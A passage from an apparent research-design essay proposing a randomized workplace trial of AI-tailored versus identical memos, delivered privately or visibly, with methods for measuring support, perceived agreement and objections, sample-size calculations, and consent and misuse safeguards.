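Suppose several firms want to introduce a new system for booking repairs. Employees care about it, some have good reasons to oppose it, and nobody will lose a job over it. Researchers randomly assign whole teams to receive one of four versions of the announcement.

| | Private delivery | Visible delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Identical message | Everyone gets the same memo, with nothing about who else received it | Everyone gets the same memo, with a list of the teammates who received it |
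| Tailored message | Everyone gets their own version, with nothing about the other versions | Everyone gets their own version, with links to their teammates' versions |

All versions of the memo must contain the same facts. If an engineer's memo mentions shorter journeys and a clerk's does not, the researchers would be testing the information along with the tailoring. The software can change the order, examples and emphasis, but should tailor them using only harmless details such as a person's job and site.

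Employees in all four conditions should read the memo on their own screens. The researchers should use a list of recipients, rather than a staff meeting, to show employees who else received it, because a meeting would also affect how closely people paid attention. The list changes little beyond what employees know about their colleagues. The researchers should also record who opened the memo and who looked at the list, because the list cannot affect people who don't notice it.

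This arrangement lets researchers measure two effects with the same teams. They compare the two tailored conditions with the two identical ones to measure the effect of tailoring, and the two visible conditions with the two private ones to measure the effect of visibility. A fifth set of teams could receive only a short notice of the facts, which would show whether any of the memos did more than inform people.

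The theory of private messages predicts that tailoring helps the sender most when employees cannot see each other's versions. To test this, researchers would have to compare the effect of tailoring in private with its effect in the open. They would need four times as many teams to detect a difference between the two effects as to detect a single effect of the same size.

### Measuring belief, perceived agreement and objection

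A few days after the memo, an outside research team asks each employee in confidence how much they support the new system, from 0 to 100. Employees also guess their teammates' average answer. The researchers can subtract the true average from the guess to see whether people overestimate support. They have to ask before the team discusses the plan, since discussion may reveal what others think.

Each team then holds a meeting where members can put objections on record under their own names. The next day, everyone can object again through an anonymous form, and management commits in advance to answering every objection from both. The form comes second because people who knew it was coming might save their objections for it. Afterwards, the researchers ask about private support again to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

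The combination of answers should help explain why objections fell. The table compares employees who received one kind of memo with those who received another.

| Private support | Guess at teammates' support | Anonymous objections | Named objections | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Fewer | Fewer | The memo persuaded people |
| Same | Higher | Same | Fewer | People feel more alone in their doubts |
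| Same | Same | Same | Fewer | People are more afraid of the consequences |
| Same | Same | Fewer | Fewer | People think that objecting is pointless |

Real results will be less tidy, and two of these things may happen at once.

To measure correlated error, the researchers could ask employees to predict something they can check later, such as how many repairs the system will handle in its first six months. They would need to repeat this with perhaps 20 announcements on different subjects. If they used only one and it happened to be too optimistic, everyone who read it might make the same mistake, and the researchers could not tell whether AI-written announcements are usually too optimistic by adding teams.

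### Treating only part of a team

A trial that gives every member of a team the same kind of memo measures the combined effect of reading it and of having colleagues who read it. A two-stage design can separate the two effects. In the first stage, researchers randomly decide what share of each team's members will receive the memo, for example none, half or all. In the second, they randomly choose which members of the half-treated teams will get it. The table shows invented results for average support.

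| Share of the team that gets the memo | Support among those who get it | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Half | 57 | 53 |
| All | 60 | – |

Within the half-treated teams, support for the plan is 4 points higher among people who got the memo than among those who didn't. An experiment that ignored teams and assigned individuals at random would produce roughly that figure. But those who didn't get the memo are themselves 3 points more favourable than people in untreated teams, presumably because their colleagues repeated its arguments. When everyone gets the memo, support rises by 10 points. If colleagues had argued against it instead, support among those who didn't get it might have been 48 rather than 53, and sending the memo to everyone would have raised support by less than the comparison within teams suggested.

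Treating a small share of each group is particularly useful for studying dissent. In Granovetter's model, a protest can fail because one person with a low threshold for joining stays quiet. Researchers could send a reassuring memo to one randomly chosen member of each of many ten-person teams, then count how many of the other nine object at the meeting. In some teams, the recipient will be someone who usually speaks first. Comparing those teams with teams that have a similar member but received no memo would show whether reassuring one outspoken employee also quietens the rest.

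The design needs more teams, because researchers must test each share of recipients in a separate set of teams. It also suits private delivery better than visible delivery, since a recipient list showing that only half the team received a memo would make people wonder why.

### How many teams the trial needs

Start with isolated people. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 4 points if individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of people in each of the two groups, or arms, is

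n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two risks.

Because teammates give similar answers, a trial on teams of m people needs 1 + (m − 1) × ICC times as many participants as a trial on individuals. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the correlation between teammates' answers.

| ICC | Multiplier for teams of 10 | People per arm | Teams per arm |
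|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 570 | 57 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 0.23 | 3.07 | 1,207 | 121 |

The last row uses the similarity (ICC) that Knoll and colleagues found in teammates' assumptions about speaking up. The ICC for named objections could be even higher, because one person's objection makes the next more likely.

With an ICC of 0.2, the four-way trial would need about 220 teams, or 2,200 people, with 55 teams in each condition. Each main comparison would be between 110 teams and another 110. To test whether tailoring works better in private, the researchers would need about 880 teams for a difference of the same size.

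Larger teams would not help much, because the multiplier grows almost as fast as the team. At an ICC of 0.2, the researchers would need at least 79 teams per arm however many people each team contained. Asking employees for their views both before and after the memo would help more. If the two answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first could cut the required sample roughly in half.

Brackwater has only 100 teams of ten. If it put 50 in each arm, the smallest difference it could detect would be about 0.3 standard deviations, or 6 points, assuming an ICC of 0.2. That is a large effect for a change in how a memo is delivered, so a firm of this size would do better to join a trial with several other firms.

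When an outcome is measured once per team, a study's statistical power depends far more on the number of teams than on the number of people. Suppose at least one person objects by name in 50% of teams, and researchers want to detect a fall to 35%. Although that is a large difference, they would need about 170 teams per arm, or 1,700 people. Counting the people who object in each team would use more information, but it would show less directly whether a meeting passed without objection.

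All these figures hold only if everyone responds. If only seven members of each team answered the survey, the trial would need about 124 teams per arm instead of 110. Adding teams would not correct the bias if the three who didn't answer were the most frightened.

### Consent when the employer is the sender

Participants in most persuasion experiments can quit at any time and lose only a small payment. Employees may worry about how it will look if they refuse to take part in their employer's study, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are willing. They also cannot easily avoid the treatment, because they need to read announcements about their own work.

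An outside research team should therefore run the trial. An independent ethics committee should approve it, and where employees have a union or works council, that body should agree to the design. Employees would receive the memos like any other announcement, but could refuse the surveys and keep their data out of the analysis. Only the researchers would know who had refused. Managers should not see results for single teams either, since in a team of ten it may be easy to guess who wrote an anonymous objection.

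A firm should tell employees that a trial is taking place, unlike in the Reddit study, where users who received AI replies weren't told. It could announce that it will vary how it writes and delivers messages over the next six months, without saying which team gets what, and explain everything afterwards. The notice may make people more suspicious of every memo. That would probably make all the effects look smaller, but the comparisons would still be fair because the suspicion would apply equally to every condition.

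Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm by inventing the investment funds and supplements that their model promoted, and explained the deception to participants at the end. An employer cannot invent a reorganisation without frightening people. The trial should use true statements about a real but minor decision, and anything employees need to protect their own interests should go to everyone at the same time. The trial therefore cannot measure how people respond to redundancies, where silence may matter most. Researchers could study those responses only by observing announcements that firms were going to make anyway.

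Named objections are the hardest part of the study. The firm must promise that nobody will suffer for objecting, but employees who believe the promise may speak more freely than usual, and those who doubt it take the very risk that the researchers want to study by objecting. The researchers could reduce that risk by tracking the objectors' pay, assignments and promotions for a year and reporting any pattern to the ethics committee.

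Employers could also misuse the results. A trial that found private, tailored memos reduced objections without changing anyone's mind would show them how to keep their staff quiet. The firm should therefore agree before the trial starts that employees will receive the findings on the same day as management.
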